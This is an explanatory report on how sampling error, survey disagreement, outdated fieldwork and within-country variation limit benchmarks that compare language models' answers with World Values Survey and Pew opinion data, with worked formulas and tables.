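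expected TVD ≈ ½ × Σ √(2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (πn))

where n is the effective sample size. With four equally common answers, the floor is about 0.02 for 830 respondents and 0.10 for 50. It is lower when people agree. If 90% choose one answer and the others get 4%, 3% and 3%, the floor for 830 respondents falls by half, to 0.012.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an even simpler floor. When two sets of shares are close together, the divergence in natural-log units is approximately one eighth of Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the share in the sample. The expected value of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so each term averages (1 − pᵢ)/n, and the terms for k options add up to (k − 1)/n. Hence

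expected JSD ≈ (k − 1) / (8n)

Dividing this by 0.693 converts it to the base-2 scale. To a first approximation, the floor doesn't depend on how the answers are distributed, but the formula becomes unreliable when very few respondents chose some of the options.

| Effective sample | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.021 |
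| 830 | 0.024 | 0.0007 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.049 | 0.0027 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 0.098 | 0.0108 | 0.104 |

These figures are for four equally common answers. Taking the square root makes the floor look much larger and also reduces the benefit of extra interviews. Quadrupling the number of respondents cuts the divergence floor to a quarter, but the distance floor only to a half. The last column is slightly too high, by about 8% with four options, because the average of square roots is smaller than the square root of the average. On the scale that Durmus and colleagues use, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a perfect model would score about 0.98 against a national sample of 830 and 0.90 against a group of 50.

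Adding questions to a benchmark does not lower the floor that sampling error puts on a perfect model's average distance from the survey. Sampling error can make a measured share too high or too low, but either error increases that model's distance, so the errors don't cancel when the benchmark averages distances over hundreds of questions.

Subtracting the floor from a model's score usually takes off too much. In the made-up example about leisure time at the start, model A was wrong by 20 points on the first two answers and exactly right on the others. With 830 respondents, the floor for this question is 0.022, but the measured distance would average about 0.21, only 0.01 above the true 0.20. Sampling error is as likely to shrink the 20-point gaps on the first two answers as to widen them, so it raises the average distance only through the two answers the model got right.

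For national samples, the floor is small compared with the errors of most models. It is higher for benchmarks based on small groups. The comparison for city dwellers in Zhao and colleagues' probe set has 120 responses per question, which would give a total variation floor of 0.06 if four answers were equally common.

A model's answers can also be a sample, if researchers ask it repeatedly and count the answers. With n′ independent answers from the model, 1/n in the formulas becomes 1/n + 1/n′. If a perfect model answers 100 times, its expected distance from a survey of 830 people is 0.07 instead of 0.02, mostly because the model's sample is smaller. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found that these answers may be less independent than they look. Its panels had 500 simulated respondents but only 57 to 120 distinct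 descriptions of people, and a model gave almost the same answer each time it received the same description. Error margins that allowed for this were typically 2.27 times as wide as margins that did not. That is a design effect of about 5, so the 500 answers gave roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

### Measuring the floor by splitting a survey

Researchers can also measure the floor directly by splitting the respondents into two random halves and comparing them. Both halves come from the same population, so any distance between them is random error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this in their study of whether language models can imitate people with several identities at once, such as Black Republicans. They split every group with at least 40 respondents, using human data from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021.

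The average total variation distance between the halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. The distance grows because each added trait makes the groups smaller. These distances were within 2% of the formula's predictions. Weights that halve the effective sample should increase the noise by about 40%, so one might expect a larger gap unless the predictions already allowed for the weights.

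The distance between two halves of a group is about twice the floor, which is how far a perfect model would still be from the full group's results. Halving the number of respondents increases the distance by a factor of √2, and comparing two noisy results instead of comparing one with the truth increases it by another √2. A perfect model would therefore have been about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 away from these groups. GPT-4o-mini's average distance for groups with one trait was 0.212, which is 2.7 times the distance between the halves but more than five times the floor. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe their comparison as conservative for this reason.

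Sampling noise also made the models seem at first to do worst on unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, where the average distance was 0.277. But the panel included few Republican atheists, and the expected sampling noise for them was 0.099. Subtracting that noise leaves 0.178, which was better than the average for more typical groups. Among groups with at least 100 respondents, unusual combinations were no harder for the models than common ones. Noise can distort comparisons between countries, or between majorities and minorities within a country, in the same way whenever the sample sizes differ.

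Splitting a WVS sample in half should keep each cluster whole. If each neighbourhood contributes people to both halves, the halves share whatever is peculiar to those neighbourhoods, and the distance between them is too small. Even a correct split measures only random error, because the same organisation interviewed both halves in the same way.

### Reliability and the highest possible correlation

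Random error also limits how closely a model's answers can correlate with the survey results across countries. Let ρ now stand for the share of the total variation in answers that lies between countries, with the rest lying between people in the same country. The true country averages then have a variance of ρσ², and the average of n respondents has an error variance of (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured averages that is real:

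R = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A perfect model's answers would correlate with the measured averages at √R, so no model can exceed that correlation unless it has been fitted to this survey's errors.

| Share of variation between countries | Respondents per country | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
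| 0.01 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

With 1,000 respondents per country, random error hardly matters unless the countries are very similar. Even if clustering reduces the effective sample size to 690, reliability at ρ = 0.05 is still 0.97. With 50 respondents, a realistic number for a group such as young university graduates in one country, a model that reaches a correlation of 0.80 is close to the best possible result.

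Reliability also depends on which countries are being compared. A question about the importance of God may clearly separate Sweden from Jordan but barely separate the Nordic countries from each other. The same data can therefore be reliable for a worldwide comparison but unreliable for a regional one.

### When two organisations survey the same country

These calculations all describe an exact repeat of the survey. To see what happens when a different team runs the survey, Glas and Kostenko (2024), in *We have come a long way*, compared the WVS with the Arab Barometer, another large academic survey. They found 16 cases where both surveyed the same Arab country, usually in the same year or in consecutive years. Both projects aimed to represent each country's adults and interviewed people face to face. Five of the 16 pairs use wave 7 of the WVS, and the others use wave 6.

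The comparison covered four questions: whether most people can be trusted, how much the respondent trusts the police, whether university matters more for boys than for girls, and whether men make better political leaders. Disagreement, measured by the dissimilarity index (the same as the total variation distance), averaged 0.16 to 0.17 for the police and the two questions about women, and 0.09 for general trust. With four answer options and 830 effective respondents in each sample, random error alone would produce only about 0.034, so the two projects disagreed on the police and the questions about women by nearly five times as much as chance would explain.

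Glas and Kostenko attribute the smaller gap on general trust to the stability of that attitude. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because that question had two possible answers while the others had four, and merging answers can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it. The smaller gap does at least suggest that wording was not the main problem, since the two questionnaires' wording differed most on general trust.

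The distance varied a great deal between pairs. It exceeded 0.20 in Algeria (2013–14), Kuwait (2014) and Lebanon (2013), but was below 0.10 in Iraq (2013) and Lebanon (2018). The Arab Barometer tended to find people more trusting and more supportive of women's equality, especially in the earlier years.

The obvious explanations for the disagreement found little support. When Glas and Kostenko weighted the Arab Barometer samples to match the WVS on sex, age, education, marital status and employment, the distance between the surveys changed by less than 0.01 in 44 of 63 comparisons and grew in seven others. Seven of the 32 surveys had many near-duplicate interviews, but removing these made little difference. An indirect test, using missing answers and the level of democracy, found no consistent sign that people were hiding their views. The fieldwork company doesn't explain the pattern either,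 because the same company did both surveys in the two pairs that agreed best and also in Algeria and Kuwait, where the surveys agreed worst.

If two surveys of the same population are 0.16 apart, at least one of them must be 0.08 or more from the truth. The choice of baseline survey can also change a model's distance from the country by up to 0.16, which is enough to reverse many alignment comparisons between models or countries. However, this evidence comes from one region and four questions, and the gaps may be smaller where survey organisations have better population lists and more experience.

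### Countries in both the WVS and the European Values Study

A similar test is possible in Europe. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges the latest rounds of the two projects, lists ten countries that took part in both. The two questionnaires share a common core, and the merged file has 231 variables, so their wording matches much more closely than in the Arab comparison.

| Country | EVS fieldwork | WVS fieldwork |
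|---|---|---|
| Armenia | February–April 2018 | February–April 2018 |
| Russia | November–December 2017 | November–December 2017 |
| Germany | October 2017–April 2018, with a web follow-up in September–November 2018 | October 2017–March 2018 |
| Romania | February–May 2018 | November 2017–April 2018 |
| Ukraine | November 2020 | July–August 2020 |
| Serbia | November–December 2018 | May–July 2017 |
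| Great Britain | February–July 2018 | March–September 2022 |
| Czechia | September–December 2017 | February–May 2022 |
| Slovakia | September–December 2017 | January–February 2022 |
| Netherlands | August 2017–February 2018 | January 2022 |

Germany and Romania look most useful for estimating how much the results would change in a repeat survey, because the fieldwork overlapped but was not identical. In the last four countries, the surveys are about four years apart with a pandemic in between, so a difference could be a real change of opinion. The Dutch surveys also differ in method. The EVS combined home visits with web questionnaires, while the WVS used only the web.

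Armenia's two surveys have the same start and end dates, language and method, and Russia's two began on the same day and ended four days apart. If the two projects shared interviewers or respondents in these countries, close agreement between their results would be little evidence of how accurate either survey is. Researchers should check whether the same interviews appear in both files before treating such a pair as independent.

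A simple use of the merged data is to compute the total variation distance between the two surveys on each common question and compare it with the 0.034 that random error would produce. If the German surveys typically differ by 0.04, the formulas for random error are nearly sufficient. If they typically differ by 0.10, a margin of error based on sample size alone leaves out most of the uncertainty.

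### What happens when researchers pool surveys

Political scientists often combine survey projects to follow opinion over long periods, and have had to deal with differences between the projects. Kołczyńska, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling public opinion over time and space*, combined 1,637 surveys from 13 projects to estimate trust in parliament, political parties and the courts in 27 European countries. The projects included the WVS, the EVS, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, but 1,000 of the surveys came from the European Union's Eurobarometer.

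The model had to account for differences between the projects. It includes a term for how much higher or lower each project's trust results tend to be than the others', and another for how this difference varies between institutions. It also gives each survey its own thresholds between answer options, because models with shared thresholds predicted worse in almost all countries.

The project terms have to add up to zero, so the model in effect treats the average of the projects as correct. This is reasonable when nobody knows the true level of trust. But if all 13 projects missed the same distrustful people, the model would overestimate trust, and its results would show no sign of the error.

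Kwak and Slomczynski (2024), in *Measuring Public Opinion Toward Trust in Political Institutions*, analysed 1,702 national surveys from 155 countries to see whether particular features of the surveys explain their disagreement. Average trust was lower on longer answer scales, and higher when the scale ran from low to high trust. Features like these, together with indicators of survey quality, explained 11.6% of the variation between surveys in average trust in parliament, 12.9% for the legal system and 5.0% for political parties. Adding the result and quality of the previous survey in the same country raised these figures to about 60%. So surveys of the same country tend to agree about whether its people are trusting, but a good deal of variation remains, from both real change and error.

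Questions about behaviour are no more reliable than questions about attitudes. Slomczynski, Tomescu-Dubrow and Wysmulek (2021), in *Survey Data Quality in Analyzing Harmonized Indicators of Protest Behavior*, collected 1,184 surveys that asked about demonstrations or petitions. On average, 8% of people said they had demonstrated when the question covered only the past year, and 17% when it covered ten years or a whole lifetime. For petitions, the averages were 19% and 30%. People have done more in ten years than in one, but anyone who overlooks the time frame could mistake this for a difference between countries. The time frame can vary even within one wave of a survey. Kołczyńska (2024), in *Advances in Comparative Survey Research and Survey Data Harmonization*, notes that wave 5 of the WVS asked people in Hong Kong about the last 12 months, while the Jordanian questionnaire seems to have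 set no time limit.

Indicators of survey quality explained another 5% to 12% of the variation in reported protest, but the direction of the relationship was inconsistent. Surveys with fewer data-processing errors found fewer people who had demonstrated in the past year, but more who had done so in the past ten years or ever. Slomczynski and colleagues have no good explanation for the reversal. Part of the reason may be that well-run and badly run surveys took place in different countries, with different actual rates of protest. Researchers can't use a quality score to work out which way a survey's results are wrong.

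These problems also affect GlobalOpinionQA, which does not adjust for differences between Pew and the WVS. If the two surveys' results for a country lean in opposite directions, the country's alignment score will depend partly on how many questions came from each.

### Why a larger sample may not help

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) is the best-known recent warning about large samples. Covid vaccination is an unusually good test because official records give a figure to compare with the surveys, but no similar records exist for opinions about God or democracy.

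A short formula shows how this can happen. If Y is the answer and π is each person's probability of taking part, the error from nonresponse is

bias = cov(Y, π) / π̄

where π̄ is the average probability of taking part. The number of respondents does not appear in the formula. Suppose that half of a population is vaccinated, and that 1.2% of the vaccinated and 0.8% of the unvaccinated answer a survey. The covariance is 0.001 and the average probability is 0.01, so the bias is 0.10, and the survey reports 60% instead of 50%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 3 points, which might at least make readers cautious. With 100,000 it is 0.3 points, and the wrong answer looks almost certain. A simple random sample of only 25 people would typically be about as close to the truth, since its standard error is also 10 points.

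Values surveys have far higher response rates than this, so the same covariance biases their results less. But fairly small differences in willingness to take part still matter. The Mexican sample had a refusal rate of 58%. If the population were evenly split on some question, and 46% of one side and 38% of the other agreed to an interview, the result would be wrong by about 5 points, twice the Mexican margin of error for ρ = 0.05. Weighting might correct only part of this error.

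A gap in the sampling frame has the same effect. The Lebanese company's list covered 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing households were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and in the former security zone in the south. If people there differed from other Lebanese by 30 points on some question, leaving them out would move the national result by 2.3 points. A repeat survey from the same list would miss the same places, so its result could closely match the first and contain the same error.

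Errors that differ from country to country also lower the ceiling on a model's correlation with the baseline. Suppose that each national survey has a systematic error of its own, with a standard deviation of 5 points on an evenly split yes/no question. Two such surveys of the same country would differ by an average of nearly 6 points, less than the 9 points that Glas and Kostenko found for general trust. In units of the variation between individuals, the error has a variance of 0.01. With 1,000 respondents and ρ = 0.05, reliability becomes

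R = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.00095) ≈ 0.82

The ceiling falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Interviewing a million people in every country would bring it back up by less than 0.01.

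## How quickly do the survey answers go out of date?

Even a perfectly accurate survey describes a population only at the time of the interviews. In late 2026, the usual baseline is still wave 7 of the WVS, whose interviews took place roughly three to nine years ago. The age of the data hardly matters for some questions, but on others national results have since moved by several times the sampling error.

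### How old the baselines are

Wave 7 is officially dated 2017–2022, but its final update in April 2024 also included interviews from India in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

| Country | Wave 7 fieldwork | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | May–July 2017 | over 9 years |
| Greece | 2017 | about 9 years |
| Russia | November–December 2017 | 9 years |
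| Guatemala | October 2019 | 7 years |
| Myanmar | January–March 2020 | nearly 7 years |
| Ukraine | July–August 2020 | over 6 years |
| Great Britain | March–September 2022 | over 4 years |
| India | 2023 | about 3 years |

Greece was surveyed in 2017 and Great Britain in 2022, so differences between their answers may partly reflect changes in opinion over those five years. If opinion on a question moves by two percentage points a year in the same direction in both countries, their answers will differ by ten points even if the two countries agree at any given time.

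The cultural map mixes more years than this. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's positions from 2005 to 2022. If a country took part in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and its values changed at a steady rate, its average would match its position in 2012, 14 years ago, even though its latest survey is only eight years old.

Most of GlobalOpinionQA's questions come from a series of Pew surveys that began in 2002. The benchmark's data file doesn't give the year each question was asked, so finding out how old an answer is means looking up the original survey.

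Newer interviews exist from Wave 8, which began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. A year later, the World Values Survey (2025) named 17 other countries where fieldwork was under way or due to start soon. The survey aims to cover more than 80 countries in this wave. The British survey is due in 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* (Policy Institute at King's), and the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules the joint survey in Europe for 2026–2027.

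As of May 2026, the World Values Survey's news page listed no public release of the wave 8 data, which national teams can use before the public can. The first wave 7 results came out in 2020, about three years after fieldwork began, and a similar delay would put the first wave 8 results in 2027. Even then, some older questions will have no newer answers. The planners intended to repeat only about 60% of the questionnaire, according to the International Political Science Association's notice *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*.

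### Eight years of change in Greece

Greece already has published results from both waves. The research organisation diaNEOsis ran the Greek survey in 2017 and again in March and April 2025, and its *World Values Survey* (2026) compares the two. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for the change, assuming each survey was as precise as a simple random sample of 830 people.

| Question | 2017 | 2025 | Change (points) | Margin |
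|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics is important in my life | about 30% | about 60% | about +30 | ±4.6 |
| Trusts the European Union | not given | not given | +25 | at most ±4.8 |
| Would not want homosexuals as neighbours | about 33% | 19% | −14 | ±4.2 |
| Men should have priority when jobs are scarce | about 37% | 27% | −10 | ±4.5 |
| University matters more for a boy than a girl | 8% | 16% | +8 | ±3.1 |
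| Most people can be trusted | about 8% | 14% | +6 | ±3.0 |
| Very or fairly happy | about 70% | about 70% | little | ±4.4 |

Sampling error can't explain the first six changes, but a change of method might explain part of them. In 2025 the Greek team interviewed some people at home and others through an online panel, whereas in 2017 it seems to have used only home visits. Online panels often contain too many educated people, who are more tolerant. In 2025, 12% of Greeks with higher education objected to homosexual neighbours, compared with 19% of all Greeks. But raising the share of graduates in the sample by ten percentage points would lower the national figure by only about one point, so most of the 14-point fall is probably real.

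The doubled interest in politics is more doubtful. In the 2025 survey, 92% of respondents said they always or usually voted, but turnout in the June 2023 national election was 53%. Many respondents must have exaggerated, or the survey reached too many politically active people, or both. The rise in trust in other people is small, but a separate diaNEOsis survey supports it, having found almost the same level, 12.8%, about a year earlier.

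Left–right positions barely changed either, but the share of people who declined to place themselves rose from 1.2% to 11.2%. A benchmark that drops missing answers would not show this increase.

### Why one age limit won't do

It would be convenient to have a rule such as "don't use answers more than five years old". The Greek results show why any such limit would be wrong for many questions. If a national result has a margin of error of m points and opinion moves by r points a year, the change overtakes the margin after

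t = m / r

years. For homosexual neighbours, m is about 3.2 and r is about 1.8, so the 2017 result was out of date in this sense within two years. For trust in the European Union, it took about one. The happiness result was still usable after eight. A five-year limit would have kept answers about the European Union that were some 15 points out of date, and thrown away perfectly good ones about happiness.

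Setting a limit for each topic doesn't solve the problem. In the table, Greek opinion became more egalitarian on one question about equal treatment of women and less egalitarian on the other. Opinion also changes at different speeds in different countries. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australia's average for divorce rose from 0.45 in its first WVS survey to 0.74 in its latest, while Pakistan's rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

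Researchers also can't safely update an old answer by extending the trend. The rise in Greek trust in the European Union probably reflects recovery from the debt crisis, which was still going on in 2017. Extending the trend between the two surveys would predict another 25-point rise by 2033, even though recovery from that crisis can raise trust only once.

The same unevenness appears in norms for everyday behaviour. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) compared ratings they collected in 2023–24 with those from a study fielded in 2000–2003. In both studies, people rated on a six-point scale how appropriate behaviours such as eating, arguing or crying were in ten situations, including a funeral and a party. The comparison of individual behaviours covers 12 behaviours in 22 societies.

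Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones in 21 of them, by 0.48. Flirting became more acceptable in only four, and its average rating fell by 0.34. The rating for arguing fell by 0.31, while those for singing and bargaining didn't change. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms have become more permissive overall, but less so for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. The plain average across the 12 behaviours rose by only 0.06 points, so someone who saw only that figure might think the old ratings were still accurate.

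These samples are weaker than those of the WVS. At least 55% of the new participants were students, and the local teams recruited people by e-mail, social media and other means. Still, the national averages for accepting homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those from representative surveys. Crying and flirting also shifted in opposite directions, which is harder to explain by differences in who took part than a shift in the same direction on every behaviour would be.

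### Do countries keep their relative positions?

WVS data from 1981 to 2022 suggest that old answers are only partly reliable for judging which countries are more religious or more tolerant than others, because countries changed by different amounts. Among the 76 countries with at least two surveys, national averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 values questions. The largest increase was on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the standard deviation of the national averages grew by 141%. Rich Western countries became much more accepting, while many others changed little. On the questions that diverged most, however, the gaps grew mainly up to wave 5 (2005–2009) and then levelled off, so the divergence is less of a problem for baselines that use only recent waves.

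Countries' averages can also move apart without changing order. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but Canada's average stayed higher.

Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn (2015) make the best-known case for stability in *Are scores on Hofstede's dimensions of national culture stable over time*. They rebuilt Hofstede's dimensions from WVS questions for two generations and compared the results. The younger generation scored higher on individualism and indulgence, and lower on power distance. But countries' scores relative to one another had hardly changed, and the cultural distances between pairs of countries were generally stable. This gives some support for still using Hofstede's scores, even though the original IBM answers are about half a century old.

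The comparison uses generations as stand-ins for periods, which works if people largely keep the values they grew up with. It misses changes that affect old and young alike, such as a loss of trust after a scandal. Each dimension also combines several questions, so opposite changes in the answers to individual questions can cancel out.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, used the answers of 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999 in 110 countries. They also found younger generations more individualistic. Economic development and the replacement of older generations drove much of the change, but lasting differences between countries accounted for roughly half of the variation in national orientations. This is evidence that national positions are considerably stable, but not fixed.

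The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if one splits a country's result at time t into three parts:

y(t) = a + g(t) + u(t)

Here a is the country's lasting position, g(t) is the change that all countries share, and u(t) is the change specific to this country. The shared change g(t) cancels when researchers subtract one country from another or calculate a correlation across countries, but all of it remains when they measure a model's distance from a single country.

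Suppose that national results on some question have a standard deviation of 15 points. Since the fieldwork, every country has moved by 10 points, and each has also moved by an amount of its own with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to where it started. A model that knows today's opinions perfectly will miss the old results by about 10 points on average. Its correlation with them will still be

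15 / √(15² + 5²) ≈ 0.95

Old baselines are therefore much safer for testing whether a model tracks the differences between countries than for measuring how close the model is to any one country.

The order of countries sometimes changes. In Australia's first WVS survey, 39% of respondents named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32% in Pakistan's first survey. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% in Australia and 49% in Pakistan. A model that correctly said Pakistanis are more likely to value obedience in children would be marked wrong if the baseline came from the first surveys.

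### When the model is more up to date than the survey

Language models learn from text written over many years, including recent ones, so they may have picked up changes that the baseline misses. Suppose someone asks a model in 2025 what share of Greeks would not want homosexual neighbours. An answer of 19% would be correct but 14 points off the wave 7 baseline, while an answer of 33% would get a nearly perfect score despite being out of date. On a yes/no question, a 14-point error is a total variation distance of 0.14, about ten times the noise floor for a sample of 830.

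On some topics, this error tends to run in one direction. If a society has become more tolerant since the fieldwork, an accurate model will look too liberal compared with the old answers. That could explain part of the liberal lean found in models, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Zerhoudi's six-model average missed a typical answer by 19.9 points, and few answers change that much in under a decade.

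Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested which period's opinions models match best. They took 75 questions common to waves 5, 6 and 7, which cover 2005 to 2022, and had models state a percentage for each answer. The score was 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The five models in this test, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, matched wave 7 best.

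The result is plausible, but the selection of countries may have favoured it. Using the wave 7 data, Liu and colleagues kept only the countries whose opinions each model matched about as well as the average of all human respondents did. Most models did worse than that average in most countries, so the countries they kept were ones where the model happened to do well in wave 7. Part of that success would be luck, which would not carry over to the earlier waves. Only five to eight countries per model remained, most of them rich. GPT-5's were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay.

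Even without this problem, the test couldn't show whether wave 7 is recent enough. If opinion has moved steadily in one direction, a model that describes 2025 will be closer to wave 7 than to waves 5 and 6 because wave 7 is the latest of the three. Daryani and colleagues' finding that recent models place countries near their latest position on the cultural map has the same limitation. Researchers need newer survey results to tell a model that describes 2018 from one that describes 2025.

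Researchers can reduce the mismatch now by putting the year of the fieldwork in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' standard prompt asked how "humans may respond" without giving a date, so the model's answer could reflect any period. Adding the date makes the comparison with the survey fairer, but the score then measures how well the model represents people in the past, while most users want to know how well it represents people today.

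### Countries where war or a coup followed

Gradual change in opinion is at least roughly predictable, but a war can change opinion suddenly. In Ukraine, both the WVS and the European Values Study finished their interviews in 2020, and Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Results on NATO, the armed forces or willingness to fight for the country could be far from current opinion, and nobody can use the rate of change before the war to estimate how far.

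The population has also changed, because millions of people have left Ukraine and others live under occupation. Suppose that 15% of the people a survey represented have since left, and that they were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to give a certain answer. Their departure would lower the national share giving that answer by 3 points, even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers also have to decide whether "Ukrainians" should include refugees abroad, whom the WVS leaves out.

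The World Values Survey's interviewers worked in Myanmar from 17 January to 3 March 2020, eleven months before the military seized power. The *Wave 7* technical report for the country shows that the data were incomplete even then. The survey team left out Kachin, Kayah and Chin states from the start, partly for safety reasons. Because the army was fighting in Rakhine, the team replaced it with another region towards the end of the fieldwork. The sample covered about 91% of the adult population, and the team had removed some questions as too sensitive.

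Myanmar also gets some of the lowest alignment scores. In Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.897 for the United States. The model may know little about Myanmar, or it may have learned from text written after the coup or from the views of groups that the survey left out, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the score alone.

New data may take a long time to arrive. In January 2025, the WVS named countries where wave 8 surveys were under way or planned, and neither Ukraine nor Myanmar was among them. A new survey in a country at war would also probably leave out even more regions than the last one.

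## How well does a national result describe the people of a country?

A national survey result sums up the answers of people who often disagree with one another. A model can match it closely and still be far from the views of many people in the country. How far depends on how much of the variation in answers is between countries and how much is within them.

### Variation between and within countries

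Take a yes/no question and two countries with equal populations. In one country 60% of people answer yes, and in the other 40% do. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average across everyone is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Inside each country, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The missing 0.01 is the variance of the two national averages, each of which is 0.1 away from 0.5. In general,

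total variance = average variance within countries + variance of the country averages

Here 4% of the variance (0.01/0.25) lies between the countries and 96% within them. The between-country share, also called eta-squared (η²), is the ρ in the earlier reliability formula.

When two equally large countries lie the same distance either side of 50%, the share is the square of the gap, so a gap of 20 percentage points gives a share of only 4%. The last column of the table shows how often someone who knows only a person's country could correctly guess that person's answer. Without knowing the country, they would be right half the time.

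| Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Variance between countries | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 90% |

Much of the dispute about national culture comes from confusing the precision of a national average with how well it predicts one person's answer. If 1,000 people in each country answer the question, the 20-point gap has a standard error of only about 2 points, so the countries clearly differ. But guessing a person's answer from their country would still be wrong 40% of the time. National averages can therefore show which country a model's answers are closer to, even when they are a poor guide to what a particular user in either country thinks.

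### Published estimates

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. On the four dimensions they examined, about 16–21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest within them.

This result is easy to misread because each data point is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, which makes the country's share of the variation look larger. Suppose that 5% of the variation between individuals lies between countries, 15% between groups in the same country, and 80% between people in the same group. Averaging over 100 people per group shrinks the 80% to 0.8%, so the country's share becomes 5/(5 + 15 + 0.8), or 24%.

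Estimates from individual answers are lower. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% for the IBM data, and a re-analysis by Gerhart and Fang that found 1–7%. These figures probably understate the importance of country, since random error in single answers counts as variation within countries. The meta-analysis is biased in the same direction because it merged the Arab countries into one region and the former Soviet republics into another, so any difference between two Arab countries counts as variation within a "country".

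Taras and colleagues argue that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. On masculinity, however, occupation accounted for 12.8% and country for 18.5%. Some of the other comparisons are odd. For example, grouping the samples by their country's economic freedom also accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance. That is more than country did, although groups made up of whole countries should not normally explain more than the countries themselves. The merged regions, and countries that changed groups over time, may partly explain this.

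Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, studied how important people consider different values. They used three sets of data:

- a questionnaire for students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people)
- a different questionnaire for representative samples in 19 European countries (42,359 people)
- WVS answers from representative samples in 62 countries (84,887 people)

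Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important to people everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a national culture, where people in a country share a view that differs from the view elsewhere. If people rated themselves against their compatriots, this could hide real differences between countries, but they ruled this out as an explanation, along with differences in how people use answer scales.

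Countries differ much more on some moral questions than on these broad priorities. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether divorce is justifiable, the latest WVS averages cited earlier were 0.74 for Australia and 0.15 for Pakistan. The limits of the scale cap how much answers can vary within each country, so in equal samples from the two countries at least 35% of the variance must lie between them. This pair is extreme, and the share across all countries would be lower. But because the share depends on the question, a single percentage for "culture" is of little use to someone choosing questions for a benchmark.

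Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, turned the between-country share into a measure of cultural distance. They applied the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how much genetic variation lies between populations, to WVS answers. For one question and two countries of equal weight, the index is

F = 1 − H_within / H_total

where H_total is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_within is the average chance for two people from the same country. In the example with 60% and 40%, these chances are 0.50 and 0.48, so F is again 0.04. A small index can thus go with a substantial gap in opinion.

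Muthukrishna and colleagues focused on each society's distance from the United States, because American samples dominate psychology, but also calculated distances from China. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a later re-analysis, reports that they used the 2005 and 2010 waves. The re-analysis added newer data for countries that had them and kept the old data for the rest. The index uses the full set of answer shares rather than just the averages, so two countries with the same average can still be some distance apart.

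### Do regions resemble the rest of their country?

Defenders of national culture reply that borders matter because regions resemble the rest of their own country more than regions abroad. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this on WVS data from 299 regions in 28 countries. They used cluster analysis, which groups regions with similar average answers without using information about borders. In the seven countries of sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of the 64 regions were grouped with the rest of their country. The exceptions were three regions of Burkina Faso and three of Zambia.

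This is good evidence that national averages describe something real, even in countries whose borders colonial powers drew. It is consistent with the finding that most variation lies within countries. Regional averages cancel out the differences between individuals, so regions can cluster by nation even when the people within each region disagree widely.

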